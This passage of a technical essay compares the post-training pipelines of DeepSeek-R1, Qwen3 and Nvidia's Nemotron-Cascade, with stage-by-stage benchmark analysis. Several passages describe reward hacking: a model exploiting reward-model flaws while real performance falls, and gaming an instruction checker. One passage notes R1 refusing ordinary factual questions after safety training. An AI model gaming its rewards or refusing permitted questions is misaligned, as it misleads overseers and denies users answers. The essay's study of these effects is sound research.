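Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. But Dev1 started from V3-Base, so the more relevant comparison is with the base model's 15.6%, which a few thousand examples raised by more than 40 points. Those examples also made Dev1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, with a gain of 25 points on IF-Eval.

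Reasoning RL then closed most of the gap in mathematics and added 19 points on Aider-Polyglot. It barely changed the IF-Eval score, so the model kept the cold start's improvement in instruction-following. The only clear loss was a 3.8-point drop on ArenaHard. The large SFT stage recovered 2.4 of those points, and the final RL stage raised the score far above its earlier level.

Dev3 gained about 6 points over Dev2 on both IF-Eval and AlpacaEval, and 19 on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek credits the AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot gains to the general and software engineering data. But Dev3 lost 5.5 points on C-Eval, 3.3 on SimpleQA and 2.4 on DROP. The final RL stage brought C-Eval back to within 0.1 points of Dev2's score and raised SimpleQA and DROP above Dev2's levels.

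On C-Eval, the two checkpoints that come straight from SFT score about 86, while the three that come from RL score about 92. One possible reason is that DeepSeek's RL data included tens of thousands of questions with answer options, in Chinese or English, so RL gave the model practice at ending its answers with the right option. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimpleQA shows the same pattern and isn't a multiple-choice test. A team that judged the SFT stage by Dev3 alone would have seen a regression that the next stage removed.

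R1 finished below R1-Zero on five of these twelve benchmarks. The widest gaps were 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond, and neither score came close to R1-Zero's at any stage of R1's training. R1 wasn't trained from R1-Zero's parameters, so it didn't strictly lose these abilities. It may have had less training. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and 41,000 on R1, and late in R1-Zero's training its answers could run to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first RL stage. Yet R1 is slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and far better at programming, so less training would have to affect some subjects more than others.

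The size of the GPQA gap is also uncertain. The original *DeepSeek-R1* reported lower R1-Zero scores than the expanded version on GPQA Diamond (73.3%) and AIME (71.0%), but the same scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. With the earlier GPQA figure, the gap is only 1.8 points, which could be noise.

The final stage also caused a loss, and there was no later stage to repair it. C-SimpleQA fell by 3.2 points, from 66.9% in Dev3 to 63.7% in R1. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained that R1 had begun to refuse some questions after safety training, and estimated that it would otherwise score above 70%. A score higher than Dev3's is plausible because SimpleQA, the English equivalent, rose by 5.2 points in the same stage. The model probably improved at Chinese facts too but lost more points by refusing questions than it gained.

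R1-Zero is also a low baseline for instruction-following. After four stages of training, R1 scores 83.3 on IF-Eval, slightly below the 86.1 of V3, the ordinary assistant built from the same base model. None of the 21 measures covers harmlessness, which DeepSeek tested only on finished models.

### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, as before. Only in the last 400 did it add general prompts and reward models that score helpfulness and safety. The full reward is a sum:

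$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The first term applies to answers to mathematics problems and uses the same checks as R1-Zero's training. The second applies to answers to general prompts and combines a reward model's score with a format reward. Which reward model scores the answer depends on whether the prompt belongs to the helpfulness set or the safety set.

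To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. It trained the safety model, which scores one answer at a time, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

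The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, which R1 writes after its chain of thought, because DeepSeek wanted to reward useful answers while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning behind them. The safety model scores the whole output, since harmful material can also appear in the chain of thought.

Hiding the reasoning from the helpfulness reward model doesn't fully protect that reasoning. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when the reward model gives a summary a high score, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, good or bad.

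DeepSeek kept this phase short because of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. A reward model only approximates what people want. If it slightly overrates confident phrasing, for example, RL will train the model to exploit this, and the longer training lasts, the further the answers can drift from what people prefer. An answer checker for mathematics is much harder to exploit. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined.

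Because of that difference, DeepSeek generally relies on long RL runs for tasks where programs can check the answers. For tasks where they can't, such as writing, it teaches the model mainly through SFT and runs only hundreds of steps of RL. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions per step, its last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, about a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts DeepSeek had collected.

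For this short run, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text. *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025) warns more generally that RLHF "presents significant challenges" when a model has already learned to reason from another model's outputs, as Dev3 had from Dev2's.

The stage as a whole added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, and raised the Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The preference rewards probably produced most of the gains on open-ended prompts, since the earlier stage of pure reasoning RL had raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard. Scores from step 1,300 would separate the effects of the two phases and show whether the last 400 steps weakened reasoning, but DeepSeek published none.

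The ArenaHard gain may also overstate R1's improvement. V3 judged the training pairs using the benchmark's own prompt format, so R1 was trained to meet a standard very close to the one in the test. Human votes still suggest that the improvement was real. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models.

### The cost of reasoning in one language

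An accuracy reward gives a model no reason to think in the user's language. V3-Base had trained mostly on English and Chinese text, and R1-Zero drifted between them. DeepSeek therefore rewarded consistency directly in both of R1's RL stages, by adding the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

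To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a small model (7 billion parameters) with and without this reward. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and held with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read. It published no such comparison for R1 itself, so the reward's effect on scores at full size is unknown.

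The way GRPO scales rewards may contribute to the drop in performance. Suppose the model answers an English question 16 times, always correctly, but the reasoning in one answer is 10% Chinese. That answer earns a total of 1.9 for accuracy and language, and the others earn 2.0. Because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, the mixed answer gets an advantage of about −3.9. It would get the same advantage if all 16 answers were entirely in English and it alone were wrong. On easy questions, where nearly every answer is correct, a small lapse in language can therefore affect training as much as a wrong answer.

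Even with this reward, R1 might reason and reply in English when someone writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### A KL penalty with a moving reference

R1's training includes a KL penalty, but it offers little protection for abilities from earlier stages. The coefficient is only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. At step $t$, the reference is therefore

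$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \theta_{400\lfloor t/400 \rfloor}$$

The penalty applies only to changes since the reference was last replaced. If a habit becomes twice as probable in each block of 400 steps, it is 32 times as probable after five blocks. Its log-ratio against a fixed reference would then be about 3.5, but against the moving reference it never exceeds about 0.7, and it returns to zero at each replacement.

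DeepSeek deliberately used a moving reference. The supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that a model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps of training on long chains of thought. A moving reference leaves it free to explore while limiting sudden changes. DeepSeek was also wary of how PPO usually applies the penalty, token by token within the reward, because this can discourage the long answers R1 needed to learn to write.

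The schedule also affected the preference phase. If DeepSeek counted the 400-step blocks from the start of the final stage, it replaced the reference model at step 1,600. By then R1 had trained on preference rewards for 300 steps, so for the last 100 steps the penalty compared it with a model that those rewards had already changed. Keeping this phase short was a more dependable safeguard against reward hacking than the penalty.

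R1-Zero is the clearest example of the regression that such a loose penalty allows. IF-Eval fell from 58.6 for V3-Base to 46.6 after 10,400 steps of reasoning RL. Not every score fell, since C-Eval rose from 90.1 to 92.8 and SimpleQA from 20.1 to 30.3 over the same period. A fixed reference might not have prevented the drop in IF-Eval, because all the training prompts were reasoning problems. A moving reference doesn't always lead to a drop either. Dev1 went through reasoning RL with the same coefficient and its reference was also replaced every 400 steps, but its IF-Eval score went from 71.7 to 72.0.

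## Qwen3: adding quick answers to a reasoning model

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers an easy question, which is slow and expensive. In April 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Each model can either write a chain of thought before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Until then, Qwen's users had to switch between a chat model, Qwen2.5, and a reasoning model, QwQ.

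The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four post-training stages for the two largest models (32 and 235 billion parameters). Each stage continues from the previous stage's checkpoint, whereas DeepSeek restarted from the base model for R1's large SFT stage. Qwen3 is therefore a more direct test of whether general training damages a model that has just been through reasoning RL.

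### The four stages

For the cold start, Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with reference answers or tests. It used an older chat model to remove problems that were hard to check or that the model could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or reasoning that didn't match the final summary. It kept this SFT stage as short as it could, because it aimed to teach the pattern of reasoning and leave the improvement to RL.

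Reasoning RL used GRPO on only 3,995 problems. Qwen excluded problems used in the cold start and looked for the hardest ones that the cold-start model could still learn from. During training, Qwen sampled many answers per problem and kept the randomness of the model's word choices steady or slowly rising, so that it kept trying different approaches. Over 170 steps, the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

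The third stage, which Qwen calls thinking mode fusion, is SFT on a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought. A flag in the prompt (/think or /no_think) sets the mode. The direct examples cover code, mathematics, creative writing, role-play, factual questions and a good deal of translation. Each direct response begins with an empty thinking block, so both kinds of example share one format and a developer can force a direct answer by inserting the empty block. In some training conversations the flag changes several times, and the correct response follows the latest one.

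As a useful side effect of fusion, the model can answer from partial reasoning, which Qwen never trained it to do. To get such an answer, a developer cuts off the chain of thought at a chosen length and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now.

The last stage, general RL, covers more than 20 tasks, including following instructions, obeying the mode flags, using tools and answering from retrieved documents. Qwen used three kinds of reward. Rules score whatever a program can check, such as a required format. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores tasks that have a known answer but many acceptable wordings, by comparing the response with a reference answer. A reward model trained on human preferences scores everything else, and is probably the easiest of the three to exploit, as DeepSeek found with R1.

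### Training on the model's own reasoning

SFT on direct answers could easily weaken the reasoning that RL had just built. As its main safeguard, Qwen took the thinking examples from the stage 2 model itself. It had that model write new solutions to the cold-start problems, then used rejection sampling to pick the ones for SFT. In thinking mode, the model was therefore training on answers it was already likely to write.

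A short calculation shows why this limits the change. Suppose the stage 2 model $\pi$ solves a problem $x$ with probability $p$. Keeping only its correct answers produces a new distribution, $\pi^+$, in which every correct answer is $1/p$ times as likely as before. The divergence between the two is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p}\,\log\frac{1}{p} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

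For a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, this is about 0.11, regardless of the answer's length. Answers from a different model would be much further away. If the two models' predictions diverged by an average of 0.1 per token, the total over a 10,000-token solution would be 1,000. Much of that gap would come from differences in phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right.

Training a model on its own answers, filtered for correctness, is also close to RL. At the first update, the average SFT gradient is $\nabla p / p$, which points in the same direction as the RL gradient for a reward of 1 per correct answer. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026). They add that RL plausibly generalises better than SFT, as it did in the street-directions experiment, because it keeps the model closer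 to where it started.

The protection is limited, partly because the examples stay fixed while the model changes, so they gradually stop being typical of what it would write. They also cover only the kinds of problem in the cold-start set, and may lean towards the easier ones, because Qwen had picked a separate, deliberately hard set for RL and rejection sampling drops any problem that the model never solves. Meta's filter for buggy code similarly removed difficult prompts from Llama 3's data. Qwen published no comparison with thinking examples from another source, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

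Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 without this safeguard. They fine-tuned it on a fixed set of 1,500 olympiad-level problems with chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, together with 375 to 6,000 school problems with short solutions. Accuracy in thinking mode fell as they added more short solutions. Those runs also trained for longer, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. On average, mixing the two kinds of examples throughout training did at least as well as finishing with either kind.

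### What fusion and general RL changed

Qwen tested the 32B model after stages 2, 3 and 4. These are its scores in thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Reasoning RL | Fusion | General RL | Change from best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +6.6 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in several languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | +8.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended prompts) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +4.4 |
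| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | +4.0 |
| CounterFactQA (false premises, in-house) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +6.8 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to length, in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | +2.9 |
| ToolUse (calling tools, in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +15.1 |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | −0.6 |
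| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (competitive programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −2.7 |

Qwen built the three in-house tests, and a fourth called ThinkFollow, to monitor abilities that its public benchmarks didn't cover. In CounterFactQA, the model should point out a question's false premise instead of inventing an answer. LengthCtrl measures how close creative writing comes to a requested length. ToolUse covers single tool calls and long sequences of them, and measures whether the model understood the request and got the format and parameters right.

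The in-house tests were useful because a team with only BFCL, a public benchmark, would have concluded that general RL did little for tool use. The BFCL score rose by 1.3 points over the two stages, whereas the score on ToolUse, an in-house test of the same broad skill, rose by 22. But outsiders can't run the private tests, and a developer that writes both the training tasks and the test may make them more alike than it realises.

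ThinkFollow measures the new skill of switching modes, using conversations in which the flags change at random. The model scored 88.7 after fusion, where SFT had taught it what the flags meant. General RL then made it reliable, raising the score to 98.9 and cutting errors from roughly one in nine to one in ninety.

The thinking examples used in fusion came only from mathematics, code, logic and science problems, while all the general material was in the direct answers. Surprisingly, thinking mode still gained 5.4 points on IFEval and 10.9 on CounterFactQA. Both modes use the same parameters, which can spread improvements as well as damage, so the most likely explanation is that what the model learned from direct answers carried over to its reasoned ones.

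The table starts at stage 2, so it doesn't show whether the later stages reversed a regression. The IFEval score may have been low after reasoning RL because RL had lowered it, or because the short cold start had never taught the model to follow instructions well. Scores for the base model and the cold-start checkpoint would show which explanation is right.

Performance in mathematics and programming declined at both steps. The Qwen Team conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. The team accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

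The conjecture is plausible, but the tasks missing from the last stage may matter as much as the ones it adds. Qwen does not list mathematics or competitive programming among the abilities that general RL targets. DeepSeek kept reasoning problems in R1's final RL stage, and scores rose by 1.7 points on AIME and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench during that stage. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but R1's results suggest that a final stage can improve general behaviour without lowering reasoning scores, at least if it still includes reasoning problems.

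### Whether the falls are real

A fall of 2.4 points on AIME is small enough to raise the question of chance. Qwen's score is an average over 30 questions with 64 answers each, or 1,920 answers in all. If the model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ and $\bar p$ is the average, the standard error from sampling answers to these particular questions is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{64}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{1920}}$$

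The right-hand side is an upper limit that needs only the published average. It is 0.84 points at a score of 83.8% and 0.89 points at 81.4%. For the difference between the two scores, the limit is

$$\sqrt{0.84^2 + 0.89^2} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The fall is about twice the largest possible standard error. The true standard error is probably smaller, because questions that the model always or never solves add no sampling noise. If the model always solved 22 questions, never solved two, and solved the other six half the time, its average would be 83.3%, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

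The model most likely got worse on these 30 questions between stages 2 and 4. Most of the measured drop came during fusion, and the further 0.5-point drop during general RL could easily be chance.

It is a separate matter whether the model got worse at competition mathematics in general. A different set of 30 questions would give a different score, and the standard error from the choice of questions is

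$$\text{SE}_{\text{questions}} = \frac{\text{sd}(p_i)}{\sqrt{30}}$$

In the example above this is about 5.5 points, and sampling each question more often wouldn't reduce it. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions does help, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. What counts is how much the change on each question, $d_i$, varies:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}} = \frac{\text{sd}(d_i)}{\sqrt{30}}$$

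A fall of 2.4 points over 30 questions equals 0.72 of one question. If a single question went from 100% to 28% and the rest stayed the same, the standard error would be 2.4 points, as large as the fall, and next year's competition might show no loss. If eight questions each fell by 9 points, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the loss would probably recur. Qwen published only averages, so readers can't tell these cases apart. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty estimates must match the evaluation protocol. For AIME, that includes saying whether the error bar is for these 30 questions or for mathematics more widely.

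The LiveCodeBench scores also fell after both fusion and general RL, which strengthens the case for a real loss. If these stages had changed nothing, noise would put three scores in descending order one time in six, and would do so on two independent benchmarks one time in 36. The case is weaker for the 235B model, which scored 85.1% on AIME 2024 at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7% when finished, although Qwen may have measured the first figure under different settings. The 32B model probably lost a little, but that doesn't mean every model loses something in these stages.

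### Small models that skip the four stages

Qwen ran all four stages only for its two largest models, Qwen3-32B and the 235B model. It trained the other six in two phases. The first was SFT on answers that the large models had written in both modes. The second was on-policy distillation on each small model's own answers, with one of the two large models as the teacher.

Qwen compared this second phase with RL on its 8B model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used only mathematics and code prompts.

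| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL on every test using a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time spent training the teacher. Qwen also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of AIME 2024 questions solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and stayed at 90.0% with RL. This is weak evidence, because the gain is only one question, as it is on AIME 2025.

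Distilling a small model this way avoids the problem of adding quick answers after reasoning. The teacher can already switch modes, so the student learns both together and needs no later fusion stage that could disturb its reasoning. The drawback is that the student learns from the teacher after any losses in stages 3 and 4. If Qwen3-32B traded some programming ability for versatility, its students learned from a model that had become weaker at programming.

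### Splitting the modes and merging them again

Qwen dropped the two-mode design within three months. According to the release log in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3* repository, Qwen released Instruct-2507, a 235B model that only answers directly, on 21 July 2025, and Thinking-2507, a version that always thinks, on 25 July. Separate direct-answer and thinking models at 30B and 4B were out by 6 August.

ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reported Alibaba's announcement that, after talking to the community, it would train the two kinds of model separately to get the best quality. The Qwen Team's documentation, *Welcome to Qwen!*, also cites community input and "insights from further research" as reasons.

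Junyang Lin, a former head of the Qwen team, gives a fuller explanation in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin says the main difficulty is the data. A good instruct model answers briefly, quickly and in the required format, while a good thinking model uses extra tokens to explore alternatives. Unless developers curate the merged data carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and more expensive. Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the two. Many commercial customers also wanted cheap, predictable answers for bulk work such as labelling and rewriting, and had little use for a second mode.

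The Qwen Team's model cards for the two 235B versions, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507-FP8* and *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507-FP8*, compare each version with the matching mode of the original model.

| Benchmark | Original, thinking | Thinking-2507 | Original, non-thinking | Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 24.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.7 | 74.1 | 32.9 | 51.8 |
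| GPQA | 71.1 | 81.1 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 88.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 61.5 | 79.7 | 52.0 | 79.2 |

The split does not explain all of these gains. Qwen had worked on the models for three more months, and it let Thinking-2507 write up to 81,920 tokens on hard problems, about twice the limit in the original AIME tests. Instruct-2507 also scored 54.3% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 12.2% for the original model in non-thinking mode. Splitting the modes could hardly have taught the model that many facts, so the training data must have changed as well.

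The two modes were never cleanly separated either. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reasoning habits show up in the direct answers of models with two modes. Instruct-2507 probably does something similar by design. It solves 70% of AIME questions without a thinking block, so it is very likely working through them in the answer itself.

The new models do show that Qwen's earlier trade-off between general behaviour and mathematics wasn't inevitable. Thinking-2507 improved on both, gaining 4.4 points on IFEval and 10.8 on AIME 2025.

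Other developers were going the opposite way. Lin mentions that DeepSeek later adopted a hybrid design with V3.1. Lin also still regards a single model as right in principle, provided that it can vary its effort smoothly. Qwen returned to the hybrid design with Qwen3.5, released on 16 February 2026 according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5* repository. The largest open version thinks by default, but developers can turn this off, according to documentation from the hosting company Doubleword. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models with both modes, includes Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7.

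SemiAnalysis, citing the model card, notes that Qwen3.5 has no /think or /no_think flags. Developers choose the mode through a setting instead, so the model no longer has to track flags over a long conversation, a skill that Qwen3 needed general RL to perfect.

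## Nemotron-Cascade: reinforcement learning one domain at a time

Five months after Qwen split its two modes into separate models, Nvidia combined both modes in one model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia post-trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base into three models: a "unified" 8B model with both modes, and an 8B and a 14B model that always think. DeepSeek and Qwen had mixed several domains in their RL runs, whereas Nvidia gave each domain its own RL stage and ran the stages one after another.

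Nvidia reports that its later RL stages rarely lowered scores in earlier domains and sometimes raised them. The *DeepSeekMath* experiment had given reason to expect regressions from training one domain at a time, because a stage of pure mathematics wiped out a small model's gains in code.

### Two SFT stages and five RL stages

The first SFT stage combined mathematics, code and science answers of up to 16,000 tokens with general data, such as conversation, creative writing, role-play, safety and factual questions. The second stage raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and added tool use and software engineering. Nvidia kept the general data in the second stage, so the model still trained on conversation while it learned to call tools and fix bugs.

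Each general prompt came with two answers, one with a chain of thought and one without. Nvidia credits this pairing, and an even split between the two modes during RLHF, with making the unified model reason about as well as the 8B model that always uses a chain of thought. On AIME 2025, the unified model scored 80.1% and the other model scored 81.4%.

RL then ran in the order below. The settings are those of the unified model.

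| RL stage | Prompts | Reward | Answer limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | General prompts, without mathematics or competitive programming | Score from a 72B reward model | 12,000 |
| Instruction following | At least 100,000 prompts with constraints such as a word limit | Program checks the constraints | 8,000 |
| Mathematics | 14,000 or 18,000 problems (the paper gives both figures) | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, −1 for mixing languages | 24,000, then 32,000, then 40,000 |
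| Code | 9,800 problems with tests | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 44,000–48,000 |
| Software engineering | Difficult bug repairs in code repositories | Similarity to a human's repair, mostly as judged by another model | 16,000 |

All five stages used GRPO without a KL penalty. Training was strictly on-policy, meaning that Nvidia used each batch of answers for a single update and then sampled new ones from the updated model.

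### What separate stages gain

Training one domain at a time lets each domain have its own token limit, as the table shows. A limit of 8,000 tokens suits a short summary but would cut off a hard proof. In mathematics, Nvidia also changed the limit partway through. The 24,000-token phase taught the model to stop rambling, and the 40,000-token phase then let it work longer on hard problems, which raised accuracy on the hardest AIME questions from about 30% to 40%. The penalty for mixing languages also had to differ by domain. A reward of −1 worked in mathematics but hurt performance in code, where Nvidia used 0.

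Speed is another reason to train on one domain at a time. A simple RL loop can't update the model until the longest answer in the batch is finished and the slowest checker has returned a score. Checking a batch of 1,024 programs took Nvidia 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds once it overlapped the checks with other work. A rule can check a mathematics answer orders of magnitude faster. In a mixed batch, the mathematics answers would have to wait for the code results, although a more elaborate training system could avoid some of this delay.

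These are mainly engineering arguments. Nvidia has shown that separate stages can produce a good model with less trouble, but it published no scores for a mixed run on the same data, so it hasn't shown that they produce a better one. Unlike the cascade, a mixed run also has the advantage of training on every domain until the end.

Nvidia built a small safeguard against forgetting into the mathematics stage. After each pass through the data, it dropped problems that the model always solved, but put each one back with a probability of 1%.

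### Scores after each stage

The unified model's scores form one of the most complete stage-by-stage tables any developer has published for RL. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs from GitHub, and IFBench tests instruction-following with a wider range of constraints than IFEval. The IFEval scores are for non-thinking mode.

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software | Final minus best earlier |
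|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 | −2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 | −0.9 |
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 | −2.2 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 | −1.9 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 | −1.8 |
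| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 | −0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 | +5.6 |

RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points without using any programming prompts. It probably did so by making the model less long-winded, so that more answers reached a conclusion within the length limit. This is also why Nvidia put RLHF first. It had earlier tried training on mathematics and code before RLHF, and found that mathematics training went faster and further when it started from the RLHF checkpoint.

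The same stage caused the pipeline's one large regression. IFEval scores fell by 20.7 points in the unified model, 20.8 in the 8B thinking model and 13.6 in the 14B model. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to an overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, together with a reward model that favours qualities people like over following rigid constraints. The next stage raised IFEval scores above their earlier level, but it trained on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests. The 16-point gain on IFBench is better evidence of a general improvement.

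Instruction training threatened to do damage in the other direction. A program that checks whether a summary is under 300 words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 280 words, and in early experiments ArenaHard scores fell. For the models that always think, Nvidia therefore combined the two rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the answer meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

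Here $z$ is the reward model's score relative to the other answers in the group. Any answer that meets the constraints gets a higher reward than any that doesn't. Among those that do, a well-written answer gets up to twice the reward of a poor one. For the unified model, Nvidia ran this stage only in non-thinking mode, where it suspected the model was less likely to game the checker. The unified model's ArenaHard score still fell by 2.1 points, and the other two models' scores fell by 2.9 and 3.6.

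From the mathematics stage onwards, no stage lowered any score in the table by more than 2.3 points. Nvidia attributes most of these changes to variation between checkpoints and evaluations, which is reasonable for AIME, because it has only 30 questions. It is less convincing for MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000. The MMLU-Pro score fell by 3.3 points during instruction training and finished 2.1 points below its peak. The other two models each finished 0.7 points below theirs. So the claim that later stages "rarely" do damage is sound, but a small loss of general knowledge or reasoning probably persisted.

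### Nvidia's explanation

Nvidia gives four reasons why RL stages should do little damage to what the model learned in earlier stages. One is that the model generates its own training data, so it keeps sampling old behaviours as long as they remain useful. Another is that RL rewards good outcomes instead of forcing the model to match particular tokens, so it can keep whatever already works.

The other two reasons concern the design of the pipeline. The domains mostly reward the same qualities, since accuracy and brevity help almost everywhere. Nvidia also kept the prompts of different domains apart and trained general skills before specialised ones, so that generic habits wouldn't overwrite specialised abilities. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in RLHF had lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2%.

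The fall in IFEval fits this account well, because it happened where prompts overlapped and rewards conflicted. The argument about sampling old behaviours is weaker, because a model training on mathematics keeps sampling its habits of careful reasoning but not unrelated behaviours such as writing poetry. The scores are consistent with all four reasons but can't be used to distinguish between them, because Nvidia didn't run the same sequence of domains with SFT.

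### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT that compared RL with SFT. The paper argues that a new task usually has many good solutions, and that RL on a model's own outputs tends to find one close to the starting model. SFT can pull the model towards a distant one, depending on who wrote the training answers.

They measured distance on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$, with $\pi_0$ as the starting model and $\pi$ as the trained one:

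$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, as in Nvidia's code stage. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and scores on six benchmarks of existing abilities, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. As performance on the new task rose, the benchmark scores barely moved with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

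To find out why, the researchers needed hundreds of runs, so they turned to a tiny image classifier. It had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind. The test of forgetting was how well it still recognised items of clothing. Suppose the starting model, shown an even digit, gives 16% to each of the five even labels and 4% to each odd one. The nearest perfect solution gives 20% to each even label. Labels that always use "0" for even digits teach an equally accurate solution that is much further away:

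$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{0.20}{0.16} \approx 0.22 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.16} \approx 1.83$$

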